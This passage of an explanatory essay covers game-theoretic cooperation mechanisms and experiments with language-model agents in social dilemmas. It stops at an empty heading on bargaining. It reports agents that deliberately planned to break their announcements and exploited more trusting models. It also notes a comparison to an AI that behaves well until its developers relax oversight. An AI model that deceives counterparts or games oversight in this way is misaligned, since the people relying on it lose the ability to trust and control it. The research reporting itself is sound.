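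The benefit is small because it comes from a single round. When nobody has a dollar in 30 per cent of rounds, the honeymoon adds about 0.16 to each player's total gain of 4.2. When this happens in less than about 27 per cent of rounds, permanent joint punishment is better. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell cite an experiment by Engle-Warnick and Slonim in which people showed more trust in the first round of repeated trust games, although this could have other explanations.

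### How many refusals are too many?

In the favour game, a player can also judge its partner by counting favours over a longer period. Suppose an honest player helps whenever its cost is 1, while a cheat hides this low cost half the time. Over 20 rounds, the honest player helps about 10 times and the cheat about 5. The cheat saves about 5, and its partner loses about 15.

The counts vary by chance, so any cut-off will produce mistakes. The table gives the probabilities from the binomial distribution.

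| Withdraw trust if the partner helped at most | Honest players wrongly punished | Cheats caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.6% | 41% |
| 5 times | 2% | 62% |
| 6 times | 6% | 79% |
| 7 times | 13% | 90% |
| 8 times | 25% | 96% |

The best cut-off depends partly on how common cheats are. If one player in ten is a cheat, about 40 per cent of the players who fail at a cut-off of 6 are honest. A player who helped exactly 6 times has about a 66 per cent chance of being honest, so withdrawing trust only at 5 or fewer would be more accurate. If half of all players are cheats, a player who helped 7 times is more likely to be a cheat than honest.

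A longer test makes fewer mistakes. Over 40 rounds, a cut-off of 14 wrongly punishes 4 per cent of honest players and catches about 95 per cent of cheats. But cheats then have twice as long to do damage before anyone acts.

The test is also meant to deter cheating. At a cut-off of 6 over 20 rounds, a player who hides half the low costs saves about 5 but raises the chance of punishment by 73 percentage points. Leaving discounting aside, deterring this takes a punishment that loses the player about 7, such as seven rounds without favours. If the punishment deters everyone from cheating, only honest players fail the test. This is a reason to make the punishment no longer than deterrence requires and to restore trust afterwards.

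A player who knows the rule can also cheat more cleverly, by behaving honestly until it has done seven favours and then refusing everything until the 20 rounds are over. It has the same 6 per cent chance of failing as an honest player, but saves about 3.1 on average. Seven rounds without favours would not deter this. Ending the test at a random time would help. Counting favours over the most recent 20 rounds would also help, because early favours would soon stop protecting the player.

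### A small chance of a committed partner

A cheat in this test has a fixed habit. A selfish player may instead behave well for as long as a good reputation is worth having. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that this can sustain cooperation even in a game with a known last round. If both players know that both are selfish, they defect throughout such a game. Now suppose that the second player thinks there is a small chance μ that the first can only play tit for tat. The argument then runs as follows:

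1. Once both players know that the first player is selfish, they defect in every remaining round, because backward reasoning from the last round applies again.
2. If a selfish first player defects after the second has just cooperated, it gives itself away, since tit for tat would have cooperated. It therefore gains once and loses all later cooperation.
3. The second player can cooperate until the first player defects. With the payoffs used here, it risks losing 1 in a single round, but has a chance μ of gaining 2 in every remaining round. If enough rounds remain, this is worthwhile even when μ is small.
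4. A selfish first player can share in these gains by imitating tit for tat, so it does so until near the end. The second player then learns nothing from the first player's good behaviour, and μ stays the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the result of Kreps and colleagues implies that nobody defects while more than 3 + 5/μ rounds remain, provided we exclude equilibria that both players could improve on. If μ is 10 per cent, the limit is 53 rounds, so the players cooperate for at least the first 47 rounds of a 100-round game. If μ is 1 per cent, the limit is 503 rounds. The limit does not depend on the length of the game, so defection takes up a smaller share of longer games. The limit is also conservative. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

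The players can cooperate even when the second knows that the first is selfish rather than committed to tit for tat, if the first is not sure that the second knows. The first still imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving the second, and the second pretends to be deceived because it gains from the cooperation. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in a laboratory and found that it predicted people's behaviour well.

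The effect depends on the kind of doubt, however. If the second player thinks that the first may enjoy mutual cooperation, but everyone knows that the second is selfish, both players defect throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, cooperation and defection from the start are both possible.

Reputation is also harder to damage in the favour game, which makes it a weaker safeguard. One unprovoked defection proves that a player is not following tit for tat, but one refusal is only weak evidence of cheating. If a partner is equally likely to be honest or to be a cheat who hides a low cost half the time, a refusal lowers the chance that it is honest from 50 to 40 per cent, while a favour would instead raise it to 67 per cent. A selfish player could therefore refuse some low-cost favours and repair its reputation by doing others.

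### Why start small?

Players who doubt each other's motives can limit what they risk while they learn what those motives are. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) analyses partnerships in which the players jointly decide how the stakes change over time. Small stakes let untrustworthy players reveal themselves before they can do much harm. But if the stakes will soon be high, such players have a reason to behave well until then.

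*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) examines this trade-off in a model where a manager sets the size of a worker's project in each round and the worker cooperates or betrays the manager. Suppose that a full-size project gives a worker 1 per round for cooperating, or x once for betraying the manager, which ends the relationship. At β = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 10, so a worker can be trusted with a full-size project only if x is at most 10.

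A worker with x = 20 gets 20s from betraying now, where s is the size of the current project. Cooperating now and betraying in the next round, when the size is s′, is worth s + 0.9 × 20s′. The worker prefers to betray now only if s′ is at most 1.056 times s. So if the manager wants this worker to reveal itself now, projects can grow by no more than 5.6 per cent per round. At that rate, growing from a tenth of full size to full size would take about 43 rounds.

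Workers with more to gain from betrayal are less willing to wait, so they drop out earlier. Hua and Watson let the manager revise the plan as the relationship develops. They show that projects start small and grow gradually to full size, and that cooperation can begin no matter how likely the manager thinks it is that the worker is untrustworthy. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that untrustworthy players reveal themselves quickly in the best equilibria, but more slowly in the outcome selected by Watson's strong condition on renegotiation.

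An experiment supports starting small, but not too small. In *Starting Small* (2016), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had people play two-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and the same relative payoffs as the one used here. In some sessions, a computer randomly divided the total stakes between the two rounds. In others, both players proposed a division and the computer picked one.

In an earlier study that divided the stakes between two rounds at random, pairs earned most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round. Participants who could choose the division moved towards a similar one, and they gained more from it than participants assigned it by the computer. This may be because proposing to start small is a sign that someone means to cooperate, though Andreoni and colleagues don't establish the cause. If the first round is worth too little, players give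 up almost nothing by cooperating in it, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how they will behave in the second.

In the favour game, the players could begin with favours worth 0.3 at a cost of 0.1 or 0.5. The 20-round test would be wrong just as often, because honest refusals would be just as common. But if a cheat hid half its low costs, its partner would lose only about 1.5 instead of 15. Starting small is the opposite of the honeymoon in Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell's model, where players can start with full trust because they have nothing to learn about each other's lasting motives.

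### Building a reputation and spending it

Assuming that some players are committed makes reputation easier to analyse, but in reality even the most reliable partner may be tempted. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, therefore assumes that everyone is tempted and that only the strength of the temptation is private. A patient seller meets a new buyer in each round, and each buyer can see how all earlier sales turned out. If the buyer trusts the seller, the seller gets 1 from low effort or 1 − θ from high effort. Only the seller knows the cost θ, which never changes. A buyer gains b from high effort and loses c from low effort, so trusts the seller only if the chance of high effort is at least γ = c/(b + c).

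If buyers knew θ, the seller could average at most 1 − θ per round. If the seller could bind itself to make a high effort just often enough to keep buyers' trust, it would get 1 − γθ. Pei proves that a seller who can't bind itself gets at most this second amount multiplied by a number below 1, which depends on private information only through θ₁, the lowest cost that buyers think possible. A seller with cost θ₁ gains nothing from secrecy and can get only 1 − θ₁. The multiplier must therefore be (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁), which gives:

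highest average payoff = (1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁)

Suppose b and c are equal, so γ is 1/2, and the seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. A seller with cost 0.6 can average a payoff of 0.7 × 0.8/0.9 = 0.62, compared with 0.4 if buyers knew its cost. If the lower possible cost were 0.5, the same seller could average only 0.47. A very patient seller's average payoff doesn't depend on how likely buyers think the lower cost is, as long as they think it possible.

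To earn this much, the seller has to repeatedly build up its reputation and then exploit it. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, buyers start out trusting the seller and learn about its cost slowly. A low-cost seller sometimes chooses low effort, so one betrayal doesn't prove that the seller's cost is high. A high-cost seller chooses low effort more often, and always does so when buyers are almost sure that its cost is low. It can then rebuild its reputation through high effort. Eventually, buyers stop learning and the seller can no longer profit from their uncertainty.

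These equilibria are the best for the seller, but not necessarily for the buyers. In any of them, a seller whose cost is neither the highest nor the lowest possible exerts high effort in a share γ of the rounds in which buyers trust it. At that rate, buyers' gains and losses from trusting the seller cancel out on average. Reputation doesn't guarantee that the seller benefits, because there is still an equilibrium in which no buyer ever trusts it.

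### When should a player stop checking?

Buyers in Pei's model see the outcome of every sale without effort. In practice, checking whether goods are genuine or a job was done properly takes effort. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines trust as checking less often. This separates trust from cooperation, since a player can cooperate while checking everything its partner does.

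They compare five strategies in repeated games where a player has to pay to learn whether its partner cooperated:

- Two strategies always cooperate or always defect, and never check.
- Tit for tat checks in every round.
- The trusting strategy begins as tit for tat. Once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the strategy cooperates and checks in only a quarter of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit for tat for the rest of the game.
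- The exploiting strategy cooperates until its partner's trust threshold is reached, then always defects.

Perret and colleagues simulate the spread of these strategies in a population of 100 players who tend to copy others with higher payoffs. Each game lasts 50 rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy is the most common at intermediate checking costs, and adding the trusting and exploiting strategies raises cooperation at every cost they studied. Tit for tat becomes rarer as the checking cost rises, because it checks in every round.

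The effect is much weaker when defection is less tempting. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is a player's best reply to a cooperator, tit for tat helps cooperation get started. Players who always cooperate can then take over, and they lose no payoff to checking. The trusting strategy remains fairly common in this game but adds little cooperation unless players make mistakes.

Trust has a second advantage when players sometimes defect by accident. Two tit-for-tat players can respond to one accident with a long series of retaliations, while a trusting player often doesn't notice the accident. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy raises cooperation most when 2 to 3 per cent of players' actions are mistakes. It also helps in the stag hunt when mistakes are possible.

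Checking less often gives an exploiter more time. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the relative payoffs per round are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator. In a game of exactly 50 rounds, 47 remain after the trust threshold. If the partner checks in a quarter of them, an exploiter profitably defects about 4 times and earns 6, compared with about 47 from continuing to cooperate. If the partner checks in only 4 per cent of them, the exploiter profitably defects about 21 times and earns 32.

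Exploitation still isn't worthwhile in that case, but it would be in a shorter game. With 20 rounds and checks in 4 per cent of them, the exploiter earns about 18.8 after the threshold, compared with 17 from cooperating. Players should therefore check more often when the relationship will end soon. In the simulations, reducing checks from 25 to 4 per cent of rounds lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in the games with less temptation.

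Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. They kept the trust threshold and the frequency of checks fixed, and did not let players regain lost trust. Letting players rebuild trust could preserve more cooperation after accidents, but it would give exploiters another chance. Perret and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people checked less when checking had a price, and less often in later rounds.

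In the favour game, players see every refusal but would need to check the reason for it. Suppose a player can pay 0.25 to verify its partner's cost after a refusal, and both players stop all favours if the refusal was selfish. At β = 0.9, the rest of the relationship is worth about 9 to each player, so checking slightly more than one refusal in nine is enough to deter a player from refusing selfishly to save 1. The checks would cost each player less than 0.02 per round on average. But a player who is sure its partner is honest has no reason to pay for a check, just as Alice had no reason to simulate an AI that always cooperated. The players would therefore have to commit to the checks, or accept some cheating so that checking remains worthwhile.

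## Do language-model agents cooperate under these mechanisms?

The results so far assume that players work out their best strategies. People increasingly use language models to trade and negotiate for them, and a model may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Researchers have begun to test this by having models play social dilemmas under different mechanisms.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that does not. They played four dilemmas:

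- The prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- In the public goods game, each of three players can keep 1 or contribute it. Contributions grow by half, and all three share them equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both prices down to 2.
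- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't.

The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and did not name the games. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Earlier research had linked defection to reasoning, but the newer models that did not reason at length defected too. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated, about half the time in the two-player games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game, and the other models took advantage of it. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the six models averaged 0.07 and GPT-4o scored −0.13.

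### How agents choose a mediator or a contract

Under repetition, the same agents had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With these payoffs, grim trigger supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma whenever this chance, β, is at least 1/2, so 0.8 is well above the threshold. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round. One version showed each agent its new partner's recent games, and a fuller version added the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.

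A mediator is an outside party that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read. A contract sets payments between players that depend on their actions. Tewolde and colleagues did not supply either of these ready-made. Instead, the agents went through four steps:

1. Each agent designed a mediator or a contract and proposed it.
2. Each agent voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties settled at random.
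3. Each agent decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.
4. The agents played the game under whatever they had agreed.

Simple proposals are enough to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does. Hiring a flexible lawyer had a similar advantage in the example from Kalai and colleagues. A contract can make each player pay 2 to the other if the other cooperates, like the promises to pay described earlier.

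### How much does each mechanism restore?

The table converts the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report into percentages of the possible gain from cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
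| Reputation, fuller history | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts have the highest average, mostly because they did much better than the other mechanisms in the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game, and the three leading mechanisms were close together in the prisoner's dilemma. The margin of error for the mediators' average overlaps with those for repetition and contracts.

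Tewolde and colleagues prove that in these games, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. The gaps in the table therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so an agent that defects because it expects others to defect is not necessarily making a mistake.

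Contracts have an advantage partly because one good proposal is enough. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and agents accepted winning contracts even more often. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the others did. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write. Claude's proposals succeeded 83 per cent of the time, and those of the other models 50 to 67 per cent. Mediators did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes identified the better action in its reasoning and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

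A contract can also move payoffs from one agent to another. In the public goods game under contracts, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would get if nobody contributed, while Qwen's was 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's payoff varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

The ranking was different in a stag hunt, where the best possible payoff was 5 and agents averaged 3.7 without a mechanism. Both versions of reputation raised the average to about 4.9. Contracts raised it only to 4.3, because GPT-4o and Qwen scored no more than about 3.5 under them. A contract may complicate the choice more than it helps when players need only reassurance that the others will cooperate.

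### Why do changing partners weaken cooperation?

Agents achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain with fixed partners but 32 per cent or less with changing partners. Part of the loss came in the first round, before anyone had a history to judge, when the models other than Gemini defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Agents then treated good records with suspicion, cooperating less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had just defected.

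A short record doesn't show whether a partner exploited a cooperator or punished an earlier defector. A fuller history can show this, and the theory relies on it, yet agents cooperated less when they had it. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the extra information becomes clutter. An agent has to interpret a record, predict what the partner will do and decide how to respond, whereas a contract states the new payoffs. Agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their decisions under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism.

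Tewolde also stresses that the experiments compare particular versions of each mechanism. Agents could vote on a contract, but they had no way to agree on what counts as a good reputation. A shared rule, such as treating punishment of a defector as good conduct, might have improved the results.

The agents did not respond to the chance of another round as the theory predicts either. In the prisoner's dilemma, when they saw only their partner's own games, a 70 per cent chance of another round produced 54 per cent of the possible gain. A 90 per cent chance produced only 32 per cent, although cooperation should be easier to sustain when another round is more likely. When agents played repeatedly with a fixed partner, the chance of another round made little difference. Thresholds for β, like those for chips in the favour game, may therefore be of little use for predicting when these models would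 cooperate.

Agents could instead judge strangers by how similar they are to themselves, as in the similarity-based equilibria described earlier. Tewolde reports early results from a follow-up experiment in which agents generally cooperated more when they were given a higher similarity score. But they responded in much the same way to random scores, and they tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. Anyone able to supply a false score could probably get such an agent to cooperate and then exploit it.

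### When successful models spread

People may copy or choose the agents that earn the most, so the mix of models can change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly raising the shares of those that earned more. After 1,000 steps, the population reached 99 per cent of the possible gain under repetition and practically all of it under mediators and contracts. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7 to 2 per cent as GPT-4o disappeared. (The method does not work for reputation.)

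Selection helped because the models that did well under these mechanisms also cooperated with each other. But it may have left very few models in the population, and it chose only among six existing models. A new model trained to earn as much as possible under one of these mechanisms might reveal weaknesses in it that the six did not. Tewolde lists this kind of test, along with deceptive opponents, as future work.

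### Do agents do what they announce?

A proposal under *CoopEval* becomes binding once the agents adopt it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied announcements that bind nobody. Five agents played each of six games for ten rounds, and every round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it intended to take and what it planned to say.
2. The agents announced their actions in turn, so later speakers had heard the earlier ones.
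3. Each agent privately chose its real action.

The agents then saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each combination of game and group was run 20 times, which gave about 126,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

The table gives results for groups of five agents that all used the same model. The first figure is the percentage of announcements that agents broke. The figure in brackets is the percentage of these broken announcements that agents had planned to break, meaning that their private plan already named a different action from the one they announced.

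| Game and temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: order an expensive dish when everyone splits the bill | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol bar: go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Tragedy of the commons: catch too many fish | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's dilemma: leave a necessary task to someone else | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
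| Public goods: keep tokens instead of contributing | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest link: make less effort when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

Across all 18 groups, agents broke 49 per cent of their announcements and had planned about 79 per cent of these breaches. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude's rate of broken announcements ranged from 0 to 62 per cent and Llama's from 10 to 99 per cent, so a model's behaviour in one game poorly predicts its behaviour in another.

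The figures for planning depend on what the agents wrote about their intentions, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how the models reach decisions. The planning prompt also asked agents separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Unplanned breaks are not necessarily deceptive. In the volunteer's dilemma, for instance, an agent that hears someone else volunteer no longer needs to volunteer.

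Agents can break their announcements and still cooperate. In the diner's dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all cooperate by ordering the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00. Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99.

Agents could also become more honest without cooperating more. In the public goods game, everyone gets 7.5 if all contribute fully and 5 if nobody contributes. Both GPT and Claude broke almost all of their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07 over the same period, while GPT's ended at 5.03. GPT agents had mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would not contribute.

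### Who gains when different models meet?

Shi and colleagues then placed one Llama agent among four agents of another model in the diner's dilemma. The Llama agent averaged 0.82 with GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after receiving all the other announcements.

According to Shi and colleagues, Llama acted as if the announcements were commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. When the other agents announced the cheap dish but ordered expensive ones, the Llama agent ordered the cheap dish and had to pay a share of the others' meals. The gaps lasted from the first round to the tenth, even though the agents saw which of them had broken their word and rated each other after every round.

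In the full results, two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents averaged 4.38, 2.85 more than the GPT agents earned. The two models behaved the opposite way in the other diner's dilemma groups, so the effect may depend on the composition of the group as well as on the models.

GPT and Claude agents earned nearly the same payoffs in this game because both ordered the expensive dish. They lied about their orders at first but soon became honest, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 while their payoffs stayed at 2. The ratings measured whether an agent kept its word, even if it had promised to defect.

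A gap in payoffs does not always mean that one agent exploited another. In the El Farol game, a single Claude agent averaged up to 8.55 among four Llama agents, who averaged close to 0. But an agent who stays at home gets 0 whoever goes to the bar, so Claude gained by using an opportunity that the Llama agents left open. (Shi and colleagues state in their main text that gaps in this game were below 0.40, but their full results include gaps of up to 8.51.)

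### Contracts in code and in plain language

The contracts in *CoopEval* cover a single choice. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests agreements about a sequence of moves. Two agents start in one corner of a 4×4 board of red, blue and neutral green tiles and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move requires a chip of the tile's colour. Both agents have two green chips, but the rest of one agent's chips are red and the rest of the other's are blue. An agent gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, and nothing if it doesn't reach it.

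The agents can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, and can later break these promises. Without a contract, agents failed to honour 32 per cent of their promises, either deliberately or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

Before the first move, the agents could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A coded contract lists particular tiles and says who will pay for the other's move onto each. The game makes these payments automatically, and an agent that can't pay scores 0.
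- A natural-language contract is the record of the negotiation itself. A separate language model reads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from an agent that reaches the goal to the other agent.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards. Coded contracts raised the agents' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. The difference between coded and natural-language contracts was clearest on the 20 boards where neither agent could reach the goal without the other's chips. On those boards, both agents reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with a natural-language one.

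Natural-language and coded contracts both covered about 1.3 tiles per agent. Each agent needed two chips from the other, so the agents usually had to trade further during the game. They proposed 3.0 further agreements per game and accepted 1.4 under a coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under a natural-language one. Agents that turned down a trade cited their contract as the reason 94 per cent of the time under natural language and 74 per cent under code. They seem to have treated a vague agreement as though it already gave them everything they needed.

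On another 40 boards, only one agent needed help. Coded contracts raised this weaker agent's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's score, although both could have gained from a trade. Suppose each agent needs six moves and the weaker one needs a single chip from the stronger. Without a trade, the stronger agent scores 70 and the weaker scores 0. If the stronger agent hands over the chip and the weaker gives 10 points in return, the stronger scores 75 and the weaker scores 65. Without a contract, no model found a deal that benefited both agents on any of these boards, and Wyse and colleagues describe such deals as still elusive with contracts.

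On 39 per cent of these unequal boards, only one agent was to receive any points from the other under the points contract. Agents with coded contracts more often split the tiles evenly, so the form of a contract affected how agents divided the gains as well as whether they cooperated.

Most of these results come from one run per board, with five for GPT-4.1. Wyse and colleagues also point out that each game was a single encounter between two copies of the same model, so the experiment can't show whether reputation would make agents keep their promises, or whether different models would read a natural-language contract the same way. The mixed groups in *When Agents Lie* give some reason to doubt that different models would.

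### Learning when to commit

Language models bring habits from their training to a mechanism they have never used. Agents can instead be trained in the mechanism itself. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this with agents that are not language models, using reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error.

In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. They all see the proposals and decide whether to commit. If everyone commits, they must carry out the proposals, and if anyone declines, all of them act freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, two agents who propose to cooperate get 3 each by committing and 1 each if either declines. An agent that proposes to defect gains nothing, because the other declines. Unlike most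 of the commitment games described earlier, this one doesn't require agents to read each other's programs.

Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and what to do if there is no deal. The training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play a number of games with their current policies.
2. Each agent uses the results to estimate how much it can expect to earn after each combination of actions.
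3. It adjusts its choice of actions and its decisions to commit in the direction that raises its own expected earnings.
4. It adjusts its proposals in the same way, but also takes into account how a change in its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit.

Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves out the second part of step 4, because each agent treats the others as part of its environment. To include it, an agent needs access to the others' policies or its own estimates of them. Zhu and colleagues also add an incentive constraint on proposals to guide learning towards equilibria with higher total payoffs. They report that their agents earned more than agents trained independently, agents trained with contracts that transfer rewards, and agents trained with a mediator.

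Zhu and colleagues assume that everyone observes the same situation, but costs in the favour game are private, so their mechanism would produce less in a single round of it. If both players have a cost of 1, they propose to help, commit and get 2 each. If only one has a cost of 1, the other proposes to refuse, and the low-cost player declines the deal because it would have to help without getting help in return. Favours would then happen only when both costs are low, as with programs that copy refusals, so the average payoff would again be 0.5.

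### Private costs and other untested conditions

The experiments on repetition, reputation, mediators, contracts, public announcements and learned commitment all used payoffs that the players knew. Experiments on price bargaining include private values, but they test a different kind of interaction.

Private costs would probably affect some mechanisms more than others. In the favour game, contracts could keep much of their advantage, because promises to pay for favours work even when costs are secret. A mediator that relied on the players' reports and made no payments would have the same single-round limit of 0.75 as commitment devices. Reputation might suffer most, because an honest player refuses half the time. If the models in *CoopEval* treated refusals like defections, about half of all honest players in any round would meet a partner who was almost certain to refuse them.

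None of these experiments tested chips, conditional disclosure, simulation or trust limits. Tewolde and colleagues list simulation and program games among the mechanisms their comparison could include next. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already evaluated language models in program games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released stronger models since these experiments. In *CoopEval*, the weakest models had the most trouble using mediators and contracts, so newer ones may use them better. But the oldest model was the only one that often cooperated without a mechanism. A stronger model may also be better at spotting and exploiting a badly written contract.

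## What would agents negotiating for different parties need?

An agent that buys or sells for someone rarely knows what a deal is worth to the other side. Its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, gives it a limit price, which is the most it may pay or the least it may accept. Neither side's agent knows the other's limit.

### Why some good deals fail

Suppose the seller's limit is its cost c, and the buyer's limit is the value v it places on the goods. A sale is worthwhile whenever v is above c. But either side can gain by misreporting its limit, like the seller in Myerson's earlier example, and some worthwhile sales then don't happen.

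Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure avoids this problem. They assume that the two limits are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, the ranges overlap, and each side can walk away once it knows its own limit. Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible procedure is ex post efficient unless an outsider adds money.

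Suppose a mediator charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But the mediator pays out more than it collects in every sale, and must subsidize the trade by the entire gain, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. If the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this gain averages 1/6 per encounter, counting encounters without a sale as 0. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller subsidy.

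The best the two sides can do without a subsidy is surprisingly simple. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson had found an equilibrium of this game in which the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12. The share of the gains that it captures follows in four steps:

1. The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.
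2. A gap of d between v and c has probability density 1 − d, so all worthwhile sales together are worth the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6.
3. The sales that take place are worth the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.
4. The share is 9/64 divided by 1/6, or 27/32, about 84 per cent.

Seven in every sixteen worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones from which the buyer and seller would together gain the least. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any other voluntary procedure does better in this case.

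### Which assumption does each remedy remove?

The remedies from earlier sections get around the theorem by removing one of its assumptions.

| Remedy | Assumption it removes | Result in the uniform case |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | No outsider adds money | Every worthwhile sale, for 1/6 per encounter |
| Joining before learning one's limit | Each side can refuse once it knows its limit | Every worthwhile sale, though some traders then expect to lose |
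| Quotas on reports | The two sides meet only once | Nearly every worthwhile sale, over many encounters |
| Conditional disclosure | Nobody can prove a limit | Every worthwhile sale |
| Trust limits | Each side cares only about its own payoff | Every worthwhile sale, if both trust limits are at least 1/12 |

The figure of 1/12 comes from the midpoint game. If both sides named their true limits, every worthwhile sale would happen. A seller with a cost of 0 or a buyer with a value of 1 would gain the most by switching from its true limit to the price that serves it best, and that gain is 1/12.

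The table omits binding commitments because they don't help on their own. The theorem already allows for a procedure that binds both sides once they agree to take part.

Simulation can even make matters worse. If the buyer's agent can always learn the seller's ask before it bids, it will bid that amount or nothing, so the ask becomes a take-it-or-leave-it price. The seller's best ask rises to (1 + c)/2, and the two sides capture only 75 per cent of the possible gains instead of 84 per cent.

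The theorem also requires that the limits can take any value in a range. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Fixed payments work in the favour game for a similar reason.

### How well do language models bargain?

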